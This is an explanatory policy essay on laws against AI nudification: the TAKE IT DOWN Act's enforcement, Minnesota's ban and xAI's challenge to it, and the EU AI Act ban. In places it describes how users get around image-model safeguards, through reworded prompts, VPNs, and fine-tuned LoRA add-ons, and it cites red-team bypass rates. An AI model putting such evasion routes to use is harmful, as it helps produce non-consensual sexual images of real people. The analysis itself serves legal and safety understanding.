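The closest measured evidence on false takedown requests comes from copyright. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield examined a random sample of more than 1,800 requests from over 108 million that companies received in six months, mostly sent to Google's search engine. In 4.2% of the sample, the material did not match the work that the complainant claimed to own. Another 28.4% of the requests were questionable, for instance because the use might have been lawful or the request did not properly identify the material.

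These were mostly automated requests that specialist firms sent in bulk for large copyright owners. The study also covered requests about Google's image search, which individuals and small businesses were more likely to send. About 70% of those were questionable, and more than a third were still questionable after one prolific complainant was excluded.

The image requests are a better guide to the TAKE IT DOWN Act because its complainants are also mostly people rather than programs, but the comparison is loose. Absurd requests should be easier to spot under the Act, since anyone can see whether a picture shows a naked person, while it often takes a lawyer to decide whether a use infringes copyright. But a picture doesn't show whether the person consented, so a request from a jealous former partner of a performer in lawful pornography will look just like a genuine one. Copyright complainants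 also made faulty requests even though they faced a possible penalty for lying. Many of the copyright requests classed as questionable, however, may have concerned material that did infringe.

The 4.2% is therefore the more useful number, but it is only a rough guide. If 4% of intimate-image requests were plainly wrong and platforms complied with every request, 40 of every 1,000 removals would be errors. Many people would accept that rate if the other 960 were genuine, but it would look worse if the 40 were mostly political satire or sex education. The researchers also found that users rarely sent counter-notices, so adding a counter-notice process to the Act would probably correct only a small share of wrongful removals.

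### Enforcement to December 2026

Prosecutors have used the TAKE IT DOWN Act's criminal provisions against fairly extreme conduct. The first person convicted, James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, pleaded guilty in April 2026. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, he had more than 24 AI platforms on his phone and harassed at least six women with real and fake nude images. He made a fake video of one woman having sex with her father and sent it to her colleagues. He also put the faces of local boys into sexual videos.

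In September a judge sentenced Strahler to 15 years in prison (Cole, 2026, *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). Very little of that can be due to the new Act, which carries at most two or three years for each offence. Strahler also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child abuse. His crimes ran from December 2024 to June 2025, and the Act became law only in the last few weeks of that period. The Act did add to the law in Ohio, which had no statute specifically about deepfakes.

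In May 2026 federal prosecutors in Brooklyn charged two men who, unlike Strahler, are not accused of threatening anyone. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography* (2026) alleges that Cornelius Shannon posted at least 360 albums of fakes showing about 90 women, which drew millions of views. Arturo Hernandez allegedly posted about 113 albums showing some 50 women, including private individuals. Both are presumed innocent, and each faces up to two years in prison. Their cases test the Act better than Strahler's, because without the harm element prosecutors might have struggled to show that men who post fakes of celebrities intend to hurt them. There are probably other cases, since Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026) described a "flurry" of prosecutions in July.

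Prosecutors have also closed websites. In June, federal agents seized CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which had published hundreds of thousands of sexual fakes of famous women, including politicians and journalists. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* describes this as the first seizure of a domain under the Act, and French police arrested a suspect in Nice. The sites' names largely indicated that the pictures were fake, but the judge who issued the warrant still found probable cause to believe that the sites were breaking the law. This suggests, but does not settle, that a forgery can count as "indistinguishable" from a real picture even when everyone knows it is fake. *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (Cole, 2026) reports that in September the Manhattan district attorney, a state prosecutor, seized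 12 more sites, which showed 1,200 people.

So far, the FTC has enforced the removal duty only by sending letters. On 11 May it reminded 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, of the coming deadline. On 19 May it opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore requests (FTC, 2026). The next day it warned 12 companies that offer nudification tools that they appeared to have no process for removal requests. The FTC wrote that the warning was not a formal finding and told the companies to contact it within 48 hours.

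The removal duty may or may not cover those 12 companies. A tool that returns a picture only to the person who asked for it is hardly a forum for users' material, and it may not publish anything. Even if the duty applies, a nudification service could comply by adding a complaints form and keep operating. Minnesota and the European Union have gone further and banned such tools.

By early December the FTC had not announced any lawsuit or penalty under the duty, and it has not published the total number of complaints it has received. The office of Senator Amy Klobuchar, who sponsored the Act with Cruz, has released a letter asking for a briefing on complaints, compliance problems and resources. Limited funding may be part of the explanation. Biometric Update reported that Ferguson and the chairman of a congressional budget panel agreed that enforcing the Act would need more staff, while the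 FTC's budget had stayed flat at $425.7 million. The bottom row of the table may overstate the risk for a small site abroad.

Nobody has published figures for removals either. On the day the duty began, Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* (2026) asked companies to report how many requests they received, how many they rejected and how many pictures they later restored. The article said that the duty was open to abuse but could be very helpful to victims, and that only the platforms can know which is happening. It suggested the end of 2026 as a reasonable date for the first figures.

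There seems to be no well-documented case of a wrongful removal under the Act, but that is only weak evidence that none has happened. The Act does not require platforms to tell the person who posted a picture that somebody complained or why it was removed. Big platforms also remove so much under their own rules that users could seldom tell whether the Act was the reason. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's compliance guide, advises platforms to notify both sides of the decision and keep records of every request. If platforms follow that advice, it may eventually be possible to count wrongful removals.

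## Minnesota's ban on nudification tools and xAI's lawsuit, 2026

The TAKE IT DOWN Act punishes people who publish fake nudes and requires platforms to remove them, but companies can still run the software that produces them. Minnesota banned the software in May 2026. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued in July, a few days before the ban took effect.

### Three million pictures in eleven days

xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which also runs on Musk's social network, X. In late December 2025 X introduced a feature that let users edit a posted picture with Grok and publish the result with one click. Many used it to put women in bikinis or strip off their clothes without asking them.

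The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued in 2023 over earlier research, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or 190 a minute. About 23,000 appeared to show children. The group judged about 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images to be photorealistic and sexualised, then applied that share to the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok had posted on X in that time, from which the sample was drawn. RAINN, an American organisation against sexual violence, gave the estimate to Minnesota's legislators, and the Minnesota Attorney General's Office repeated it in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

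With a sample of that size, the sampling error on the 3 million estimate is only about 30,000 either way. The figure for children is based on about 100 pictures, so its range is roughly 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone. It also depends on someone's judgment of ages by eye.

The group's choice of what to count matters more than its sampling. It counted pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, along with much more explicit ones, and it did not see the users' requests or the original photographs. It therefore could not tell how many pictures showed real people, how many of those people had agreed, or how many were already wearing a bikini. The number of women Grok undressed against their will was probably well below 3 million. However, the estimate left out pictures that users made in Grok's own app and never posted on X.

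In January X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit real people into revealing clothes. Minnesota legislators went ahead with a bill on nudification tools, which passed the House 132 to 1 and the Senate 65 to 0, according to the Minnesota House of Representatives' *Rep. Jess Hanson blasts Elon Musk’s challenge of Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026).

### The statute clause by clause

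The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* defines "nudify" as altering or generating a picture or video so that it shows an intimate part that an original, unaltered picture of an identifiable person did not show, and is so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the intimate part belongs to that person. Someone is identifiable if they or anyone else could identify them from the picture or from personal information displayed with it.

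This works well when a user uploads a photograph. It is less clear what happens when a user only types an actress's name and asks for a nude, since there may be no original to compare with the result. The word "generated" suggests that legislators wanted to cover this case too, but a company could dispute that reading.

The Act borrows its definition of "intimate part" from Minnesota's law on sexual assault. Gizmodo quotes the list as "primary genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks, or breast of a human being". The list is sensible for a law against unwanted touching, but in a law about pictures it covers far more than nudity. Running shorts can show an inner thigh, and the list does not distinguish a man's breast from a woman's. The federal Act, by contrast, does not cover a fake of a woman in a bikini.

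State lawyers accept that the ban covers swimwear. They say it prohibits editing a picture of a fully clothed man to show him in tight trunks, because he did not choose to appear that way, but does not prohibit editing a picture of a competitive swimmer who chose to wear them. This reading at least fits the law's wording, under which the ban depends on what the original picture showed.

The law mainly applies to anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service. They must not let users access, download or use it to nudify a picture, and must not nudify a picture for a user. Nobody may advertise or promote a nudification service, whether or not they own it. RAINN had told legislators about advertisements on mainstream social media with slogans such as "Undress Any Girl You Want". A user who asks for the picture does not break this law, so the schoolboy could be held responsible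 for his classmate's picture only under a different one.

Because the ban uses the word "download," it seems to cover a developer who releases an open-weight model that can undress a person in a photograph, even though the developer cannot see or stop what people do with the model after downloading it.

The Act's one exemption covers services that require the user's "technical skill" to nudify a picture. The Act defines this as substantial use of a person's own technical or artistic ability "in directing, shaping, or controlling the output". The exemption depends on what the service requires, so a professional illustrator's skill does not exempt Grok when she uses it. The skill needed to install a program probably does not count, because the skill must be used in making the picture.

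The person shown can sue the service for up to three times actual losses, including mental suffering, and for punitive damages, legal fees and a court order. A Minnesota court can hear the case if either side lives in the state. The attorney general can also seek a civil penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The penalties go to a state account for victims of crime (Davis and Pampuch, *Act Summary*, 2026).

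The Act does not change Section 230, so a company could still argue that the federal law protects it from liability for pictures its users request. xAI did not rely on that argument. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists only First Amendment claims.

### What the Act leaves out

The Act imposes strict liability, meaning that a company can be liable without knowledge, intent or carelessness. However, the Act says a company must not "allow" a user to nudify a picture, and a court might decide that a company does not allow something it has tried hard to prevent. The attorney general's lawyers did not offer that reading when xAI objected to strict liability. They replied that xAI clearly knew how to find and count illegal uses and had still failed to stop them.

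The Act also has no exception for consent. State lawyers say none is needed because an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one, but that does not help someone who wants to see how a swimsuit would look on her before she buys it. A better reason to omit the exception is that a company cannot check consent, so a schoolboy could tick a box saying his classmate had agreed. RAINN told legislators that, in one study, fewer than half of nudification apps asked about consent.

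The Act has no safe harbour either. A company with an excellent filter faces the same penalty for each picture that gets through as a company with no filter, although a judge could set a lower amount. xAI also objected that the Act has no exceptions for material with political, scientific, educational, journalistic, artistic, medical or religious value.

A good filter may indirectly help a company claim the exemption. If only a skilled person can get a forbidden picture out of a service, the company could argue that the service "requires" technical skill. This would stretch the wording, since writing a clever request is different from shaping a picture. No court has yet decided what the exemption means.

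### Five test images

The table applies the Act to five pictures, all realistic and all of recognisable people.

| Picture | Does the service break the law? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| A classmate undressed by an app | Yes | The original showed her clothed |
| A consenting model, edited from a dress into swimwear | Yes, on the state's reading | Inner thighs are intimate parts, and her consent is irrelevant |
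| A surgeon's preview of breast surgery, made from a clothed photograph | Probably, if the software does the work | There is no medical exception |
| A shirtless politician in satire | Unclear | Whether realism concerns the chest or the whole scene |
| A fake nude made by hand in a photo editor | No | The technical-skill exemption |

The classmate's picture is exactly what legislators had in mind, and it doesn't matter whether the schoolboy shows it to anybody.

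Whether the service breaks the law depends on which photograph the designer starts with. If the model posed in a bikini and the designer only changes the fabric, the new picture shows nothing the original didn't, and the designer can try any number of fabrics. If she posed in a dress and the designer changes it to a bikini, the service breaks the law. The designer can avoid this by photographing her in swimwear first, but that removes much of the reason for using the software.

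The surgeon could also start from an undressed clinical photograph. That edit would probably be lawful because the original already shows the breast. Software that requires the surgeon to shape the result by hand might qualify for the exemption. A patient who had asked for the preview would be unlikely to sue, but the attorney general could seek a penalty without her permission.

xAI's own example of satire was an AI-generated picture of two heavily built politicians, Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker and former New Jersey Governor Chris Christie, as sumo wrestlers. State lawyers answer that the realism condition excludes all parody, because parody is something that nobody could reasonably take as fact. The federal appeals court had read Minnesota's election deepfake law in a similar way when it found that the law did not threaten Christopher Kohls's labelled videos.

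The election law, though, concerns whether viewers would believe that the person said or did something, whereas the nudification law concerns whether they would believe that an intimate part belongs to the person. Viewers would know that Pritzker is not a sumo wrestler, but they might still assume that the chest in the picture looks like his. The satirist's finance minister in a barrel and braces raises the same problem.

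State lawyers also suggested that a satirist who wants a picture of a shirtless politician could make it in Photoshop, where it would be easier to recognise as fake. The satirist would need that alternative only if the law did not exempt all parody.

The last picture shows a kind of harm that the exemption leaves outside the ban. A man who spends an evening putting a colleague's face on a naked body can humiliate her just as badly as Grok could, yet the company that sold him the editor has not violated the ban. He may commit a federal crime if he publishes the picture. The exemption is still defensible, because fakes that take an evening each will never number 190 a minute. But it will be hard to apply as photo editors add tools that fill in part of a picture from a typed description, because a program with such a tool may no longer require skill, even if most of its users are skilled.

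### What an imperfect filter could cost

No filter blocks every attempt to create a prohibited picture. If users make 1,000,000 attempts to create pictures that the Act covers and a filter misses only 0.01% of them, the attorney general could seek up to $50 million for the resulting 100 violations. The table shows the same calculation for other filters.

| Share of covered attempts that get through | Violations per 1,000,000 attempts | Maximum penalties |
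|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | $25 billion |
| 0.52% | 5,200 | $2.6 billion |
| 0.01% | 100 | $50 million |
| 0.0001% | 1 | $500,000 |

The second row uses the rate at which OpenAI's September 2026 image editor still displayed unsafe sexual images when testers tried to break its rules. Those testers were trying harder than most users, and OpenAI's rules differ from Minnesota's, so the row gives only a rough idea of what a current filter might miss. The amounts are maximums, and it is hard to imagine a court ordering a $25 billion penalty, but a company planning its budget still has to consider them.

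The penalty also gives companies a reason to refuse requests that are probably lawful. If an edit earns a company one cent, and the attorney general collects the full penalty for one in every 1,000 violations, a violation costs the company $500 on average. The company would then expect to lose money on any edit with more than a 1 in 50,000 chance of breaking the law. Many requests to put a man in running shorts would exceed that chance.

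Texas's 2025 law instead makes a company's liability depend on what it knew. Under such a rule, a company would not be liable for 100 pictures that slipped past a serious filter without its knowledge. But a company may then prefer not to look for misuse, and lawmakers or courts must decide how much knowledge is enough to make it liable, which is hard. xAI knows that people use Grok to make abuse images, since its complaint says it had already sent the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children more than 70,000 reports in 2026, but it does not know in advance which request will produce the next one.

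A legislature could combine the two approaches by making companies liable without proof of knowledge, unless they can show that they tested their filter, met a published standard and fixed failures promptly. Minnesota could then still hold careless services liable, and companies could work out what they had to do to avoid liability.

### Whether the ban regulates speech or a feature

xAI sued Attorney General Keith Ellison in the federal court in Minnesota. Its complaint, a court filing of 27 July, describes the Act as an overbroad restriction on speech that depends on content. According to Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, the company complained that liability turns only on whether a user managed to create a forbidden picture. It accepted that Minnesota has a legitimate interest in stopping people from spreading fake nudes of others.

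xAI also described Grok's harmless uses, such as restoring family photographs and drawing dinosaurs for kindergarten classes to colour in. These do not help its case much, because nobody disputes that they are lawful under the Act. The swimwear, the sumo wrestlers and the consenting adults are much better examples. However, xAI brought a facial challenge, which depends on how common such pictures are, and state lawyers pointed out that it had given no figures.

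The state first argues that the Act regulates a product feature, not speech. Its lawyers cite the *Defense Distributed* ruling on computer code for 3D-printed guns, and another appeals court's comparison of software that unlocks copyrighted works to lock picks for breaking into bookshops. They add that users may have something to express, but that xAI only provides the tool.

That argument suits a website whose only purpose is to undress people. But Grok uses the same editing function to change a dress, a background or a body, and whether an edit is unlawful depends on what the finished picture shows, so the ban looks like a rule about content. The state replies that the purpose of a rule matters, and that this one treats nudified images of politicians and pop stars the same. In a declaration that also helps the state, an xAI employee describes image editing as something the company can switch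 off selectively.

The level of scrutiny may decide the case. If the judges regard the Act as a content-neutral rule about products, it faces intermediate scrutiny, which does not require the least restrictive means. If they apply strict scrutiny, the lack of a consent exception and the inclusion of inner thighs become serious problems, because Minnesota could easily have worded the Act more narrowly. State lawyers argue that the Act would survive either test.

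xAI said that Minnesota could use existing laws, such as its own deepfake statute and the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The state compared this to putting out buckets in a flooding room without stopping the leak. Removal laws help only after somebody has seen the picture, and prosecutors must be able to identify the offender. RAINN reported that more than half of victims do not know who did it.

The strongest evidence for acting before pictures are published came from three women who testified to a House committee in February 2026. A man they knew and trusted had made sexual fakes of them and of dozens of other women. One of the three, Jessica Guistolise, said that he had used a family photograph from her private Facebook account. Another, Molly Kelly, was six months pregnant when she found out, and stopped going to work because she did not know where the pictures were. A ban on publishing such pictures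 does little for a woman who cannot prove that anybody has published hers. The women's testimony suggests that making a picture can do a lot of harm by itself, although xAI correctly argued that making one and spreading it raise different interests.

The state's legal precedents are less convincing than its witnesses. It relies on *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), in which the Supreme Court let copyright owners sue file-sharing companies because they had distributed their software with the aim of promoting infringement. Minnesota's Act requires no such aim. The state also cites *Casillas*, which upheld a ban on sharing real intimate images, but that ban applied only to sharing without consent and had seven exceptions.

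People have also begun to sue xAI under older laws. Five children have brought a class action, two Arkansas families have sued over images of their daughters, and a British member of parliament has sued over fakes of herself. According to the state, xAI's parent company, SpaceX, has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses from these and other claims. If the lawsuits succeed, they would suggest that victims can hold the maker of a tool responsible without a special statute. But the lawsuits have already taken months, and all of them concern images that have already been made.

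The state's last argument is that xAI cannot speak for users it bans, because it already forbids the same conduct. xAI's terms prohibit users from nudifying real people. The company suspended 50,000 accounts in 2026 and, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026), has sued users for allegedly getting around its filters. The state is only partly right, because xAI's interests conflict with those of the schoolboy but match those of the swimwear designer and the satirist, whom an overbreadth challenge is supposed to protect.

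### From the lawsuit to the pause

xAI asked for an emergency order on 29 July, two days after it sued. Judge Donovan Frank refused on 31 July. In his two-page *Order* (Frank, 2026), he reasoned that a company which had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law could hardly be facing immediate harm. The law took effect the next day.

xAI then asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked the law until the end of the case. A court deciding on one considers whether the challenger is likely to win, whether it will suffer harm that money cannot repair, how that compares with the harm to the other side, and what is best for the public.

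On 18 August, the day before the hearing, the US Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which gives the federal government's views on a case between other parties. The department argued that Minnesota's law went further than federal law and warned that a patchwork of state rules could slow the AI industry, but according to Gizmodo it did not explicitly ask the judge to grant the injunction. A state law is not unconstitutional merely because it goes further than a federal one, and the warning about a patchwork is an argument for Congress to consider. The filing still helped xAI by putting the federal government on its side of the argument against a state whose legislature had been almost unanimous.

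Frank refused the injunction on 4 September. He found that xAI had waited too long and had not shown that it would soon lose money or users, and that the public interest favoured the state. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes him calling the harm from the technology "undisputed". He did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) quotes a passage in which he called the constitutional issues complex, particularly with a new technology.

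xAI appealed the same day. On 2 October the Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit granted it an injunction and paused enforcement during the appeal. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), which relied on a local CBS report.

Courts do not usually grant such a request unless they think the challenger has a fair chance of winning, so the order is encouraging for xAI, but it is hard to infer more. The judges may have thought the whole law was too broad, that xAI's delay mattered less than Frank believed, or that the question was serious enough to keep things as they were. Eight months earlier, the same court had refused to help a Minnesota legislator who waited 16 months to challenge the election deepfake law, but xAI had waited only three months.

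It is also unclear whom the order protects. News reports described the law as on hold, but xAI had asked Frank to stop enforcement only against itself, and federal courts can now generally protect only the parties before them. The order may therefore not protect a small nudification site. The lawsuit names only the attorney general as a defendant, so the order may not prevent a woman from suing a service for damages.

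### What Grok users in Minnesota lost

While the law was in force, xAI ran a different version of Grok in Minnesota. Ticong (2026) reported in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* that the company had disabled what it called nudification capability for users in the state and added location-based restrictions, and that moderation of image-editing requests from Minnesota had risen by more than 10%.

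These changes are hard to reconcile with the state's claim that the Act and xAI's rules forbid the same conduct. If that were true and xAI was enforcing its rules, it would have had nothing to switch off in Minnesota. Either xAI was still failing to block some nudification elsewhere, or the Act covers pictures that xAI allows, such as those of people in ordinary swimwear, and probably both are true.

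The 10% increase is the closest available measure of the Act's over-reach, but it is a weak one. It comes from a company trying to show that the law was doing damage. It is unclear from Ticong's account whether refusals rose from 100 to 110, for example, or by ten percentage points, which could be a much larger change. The figure also doesn't separate lawful requests from attempts to make nude images of a classmate. xAI could settle most of these questions by publishing a sample of the requests that it refused in Minnesota and would have accepted in Wisconsin.

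Blocking by location is also easy to evade. A determined schoolboy could reach the Wisconsin version of Grok through a virtual private network, which makes a user appear to be somewhere else. Most designers, however, would probably accept the refusal or use another program.

It is unclear whether xAI restored the missing features in Minnesota after 2 October. The order removed the immediate threat of penalties from the attorney general, but xAI would have some reason to leave the restrictions in place if it expected to lose the appeal.

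## The European Union's ban on nudification systems, in force since December 2026

Under the European Union's ban on nudification systems, a company may offer a general image editor that has adequate safeguards, even if somebody occasionally gets around them. Minnesota's Act is stricter, because a company with an excellent filter can still owe a penalty for each forbidden picture that gets past it.

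### How the ban entered the AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, lists forbidden practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (November 2025) proposed simplifying the Act and postponing some of its duties, but did not propose a ban on nudification. A few weeks later, users of X began using Grok to undress women in photos, which probably prompted lawmakers to add one. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the Council, which represents the national governments, and the European Parliament each added a ban to their negotiating positions.

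Parliament and the Council agreed on a joint text on 7 May (European Commission, *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*, 2026). Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council followed on 29 June. The vote is a poor measure of support for the ban, because members were voting on the whole package, including the postponements. Companies had until 2 December to comply, according to the European Parliament.

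### What the ban covers

The EU prohibits anyone from placing on its market, putting into service or using an AI system that generates or manipulates realistic images, video or sound of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without their "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent" (quoted in Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A parallel ban covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material, including wholly synthetic material, some of which the US Constitution protects.

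Taken alone, those words might outlaw most general image generators, because a persistent user can get a forbidden picture out of almost any of them. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) therefore limits what providers, the companies that develop AI systems and offer them under their own names, must do. A provider breaks the law in either of two situations:

- It offers a system intended to make the prohibited material.
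- The prohibited material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome of the system, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that comes to light.

A website that advertises undressing falls under the first rule, and an image editor without a filter falls under the second. Companies may still develop models that can draw naked bodies. Even a system intended for sexual pictures of real people can be lawful if its provider can reliably collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown.

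A deployer, meaning a person or organisation that uses an AI system, breaks the ban only by using the system to make prohibited material. Editing landscapes with an unsafe program doesn't break it, and neither does getting a nude picture by accident. Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, a post on a Swedish campaign blog, writes that the ban also binds private individuals. That is doubtful, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. A schoolboy who uses his phone to make a fake nude picture of a classmate is probably outside the ban, although national criminal law may apply to him.

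The ban does not cover edits to an existing intimate picture that change neither the exposure of the body nor the nature of any sexual activity. A photographer can brighten a nude, change its background or add a title. Editing out a sheet that covers part of the body would need the explicit consent of the person depicted.

The ban on child abuse material exempts people who have a "without right" defence under national law. This can protect police investigators and people who test systems for compliance. The exemption depends on each country's law, so a test that is lawful in one member state may be a crime in another.

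Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, though, the limit is whichever is lower. The amendments extended this rule to somewhat larger companies as well, according to Cuatrecasas. The difference is large for the businesses that prompted the ban:

| Company | Annual turnover | 7% of turnover | Maximum fine |
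|---|---|---|---|
| Small nudification site | €400,000 | €28,000 | €28,000 |
| Small software company | €10 million | €700,000 | €700,000 |
| Large company | €300 million | €21 million | €35 million |
| Very large company | €100 billion | €7 billion | €7 billion |

The first row is realistic. In July 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, estimated that 85 nudification sites together earned up to $36 million a year, an average of about $420,000 each. A fine of 7% of revenue would be a small expense for such a site, so an order to withdraw from the market matters more, if authorities can enforce it.

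### Where the five test images come out differently

In April 2026, *Addition to the AI Act*, a brief for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026), welcomed the planned ban but warned that it must not apply to legitimate uses. The final text of the ban avoids several of the problems in Minnesota's law.

The EU ban allows the dress designer to turn her consenting model's dress into swimwear. Its list of intimate parts consists of the genitals, pubic area, anus, bare buttocks and bare female breasts, nipples or areolae. It leaves out inner thighs, which create the problem for the designer under Minnesota's law. The legislators also named try-on applications as an example of lawful use. If a very small bikini exposed the model's buttocks, her consent would have to be explicit.

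A surgeon may use a nudification system to preview a breast operation from a clothed photograph if the patient explicitly consents. Doctors may also use one for diagnosis or treatment when a patient cannot consent, for instance in an emergency.

A picture of a shirtless male politician is lawful because a man's chest is not on the list of body parts. xAI's example of two politicians as sumo wrestlers is lawful if it shows them from the front, but perhaps not if it shows them from behind, because a sumo wrestler's belt leaves the buttocks bare. Minnesota's law left it unclear whether an absurd scene makes a picture unrealistic. Under the EU's rule it does not, because only the face, voice or body has to be credible, so a picture of a finance minister standing naked on the moon would count as realistic. The ban does not cover cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, but it has no general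 exception for satire or matters of public interest. A television studio in Europe that used AI to make a scene like *South Park*'s naked President Trump could therefore break the law.

The ban does not cover a fake nude made by hand in a photo editor without AI. But it has no exemption like Minnesota's for services that require technical skill, so a professional who makes the same picture with the editor's AI tools would break the law.

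The company's liability for the classmate's picture differs between Minnesota and the EU only if the schoolboy uses a general image editor. The company behind the editor would then be liable for that one picture in Minnesota, but in the EU only if its safeguards were inadequate.

### What counts as adequate and reproducible

Recital 12 of the amending law contains most of the available guidance. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs that introduce and explain an EU law. They are not binding, but courts use them to interpret the law. Under Recital 12, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. They might include removing certain pictures from the training data, training the model to refuse, screening requests, checking generated pictures, and acting on reports of abuse.

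The state of the art will change, so a filter that is adequate in December 2026 may not be adequate two years later. Copying competitors is also not enough, because the safeguards must work. A provider needs test results showing that they do, including against foreseeable tricks, such as rewording a request, that users can play without "significant technical modification" of the system.

"Reproducible" is harder to define. It presumably excludes a result that nobody can get again, but the legislators did not say how often a method must work. Suppose each attempt has an independent 0.52% chance of success, the rate at which testers got unsafe sexual images out of OpenAI's September 2026 editor. Someone who tried 133 times would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. A regulator could call that reproducible because a patient person can repeat it, while the company could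 answer that a failure rate of one in 192 under deliberate attack shows that its safeguards are adequate. Both could be right, in which case the company would be within the law.

The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* announced draft guidelines on the day the ban began, with comments open until 8 January 2027. Companies therefore had to comply before the guidelines were final. The guidelines will not bind courts, and no court has interpreted the ban yet.

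Consent is likely to cause the most refusals of lawful requests. A general editor cannot check whether the person shown has consented, so its provider will probably refuse every request for a realistic nude of a recognisable person, including requests from adults who want one of themselves. The law permits those pictures but does not require any company to make them. However, a filter in Europe can target nudity, which software recognises fairly well, and allow ordinary swimwear. A European version of Grok should therefore need fewer refusals than the Minnesota version did, though nobody has published figures.

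The legislators argued that the ban is a proportionate limit on freedom of expression because it covers only realistic pictures of identifiable people, allows pictures made with the person's consent, and requires only reasonable safeguards from general-purpose tools. These are good arguments, and they answer most of xAI's objections in Minnesota. They are weakest for satirical nude pictures of politicians, since European courts usually give political satire strong protection.

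### Open-weight models

The AI Act exempts much free and open-source software, but the exemption does not cover practices forbidden by Article 5. Giving a system away also counts as placing it on the market. However, the ban covers AI systems, which the Act distinguishes from models. A model is a file of numbers, called weights, that needs other software, such as an interface, before people can use it.

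Alexandersson thinks the ban can cover someone who modifies a general model and offers a finished system for undressing people, but finds it less clear whether it covers someone who distributes only the weights. This seems right. Even if the ban does apply, the developer of a general open-weight model has some protection, because the corrective measures expected of a provider depend on how it released the system, and nobody can recall a file that people have already downloaded.

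It is unclear how much safety a developer must build in beforehand. Filters that run alongside the model are easy to delete, as early users of Stable Diffusion found. Removing nudity from the training data is more robust, because a model trained on few images of naked bodies draws them badly. But users can restore this ability by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new pictures. How far the ban applies to open-weight developers may depend on whether this counts as significant technical modification.

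Fine-tuning takes little effort. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), by Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute, analysed the names, descriptions and other metadata of models on two public websites, Hugging Face and Civitai. It found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants, mostly on Civitai, that people had fine-tuned to reproduce a particular person's likeness. These deepfake variants had been downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022. About 96% depicted women, from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Many were small add-on files, known as LoRAs, which people could make from as few as 20 pictures in about 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

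The researchers relied on metadata, which often signalled a sexual purpose. They did not count nude pictures, and download figures do not show how people used the files. The ban's test of intention would also be hard to apply to these add-ons. One person can publish an add-on that reproduces an actress's face, supposedly for portraits, and another can publish one that draws naked bodies. A user can combine them at home to produce nude images of her, though neither publisher has offered a system that does this.

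Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, after losing its card payment processor. By July, users had moved more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, according to the technology news site 404 Media. That is far fewer than 35,000, so losing payment services probably did make the models harder to find, although the two counts used different methods.

The ban is easier to apply to browser-based tools than to model files. Anyone who runs such a tool for the public offers a working system, so the uncertainty about bare weights does not help them. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a European watchdog's finding that seven of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face would undress a woman on a plain request, and that only 3% of tools had any moderation.

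### Nudification sites after the ban

The AI Act applies to providers who place systems on the EU market, wherever they are established, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. However, collecting a fine from an anonymous company outside the EU would be difficult.

On the day the ban began, Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten most-visited nudification websites were still accessible in Germany and Italy. The ten had drawn 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide. Indicator, which published the article, also tested ten sites by uploading a photorealistic AI-generated picture. None rejected the picture because of its content, eight began the undressing process without payment, and six showed a nude result for free.

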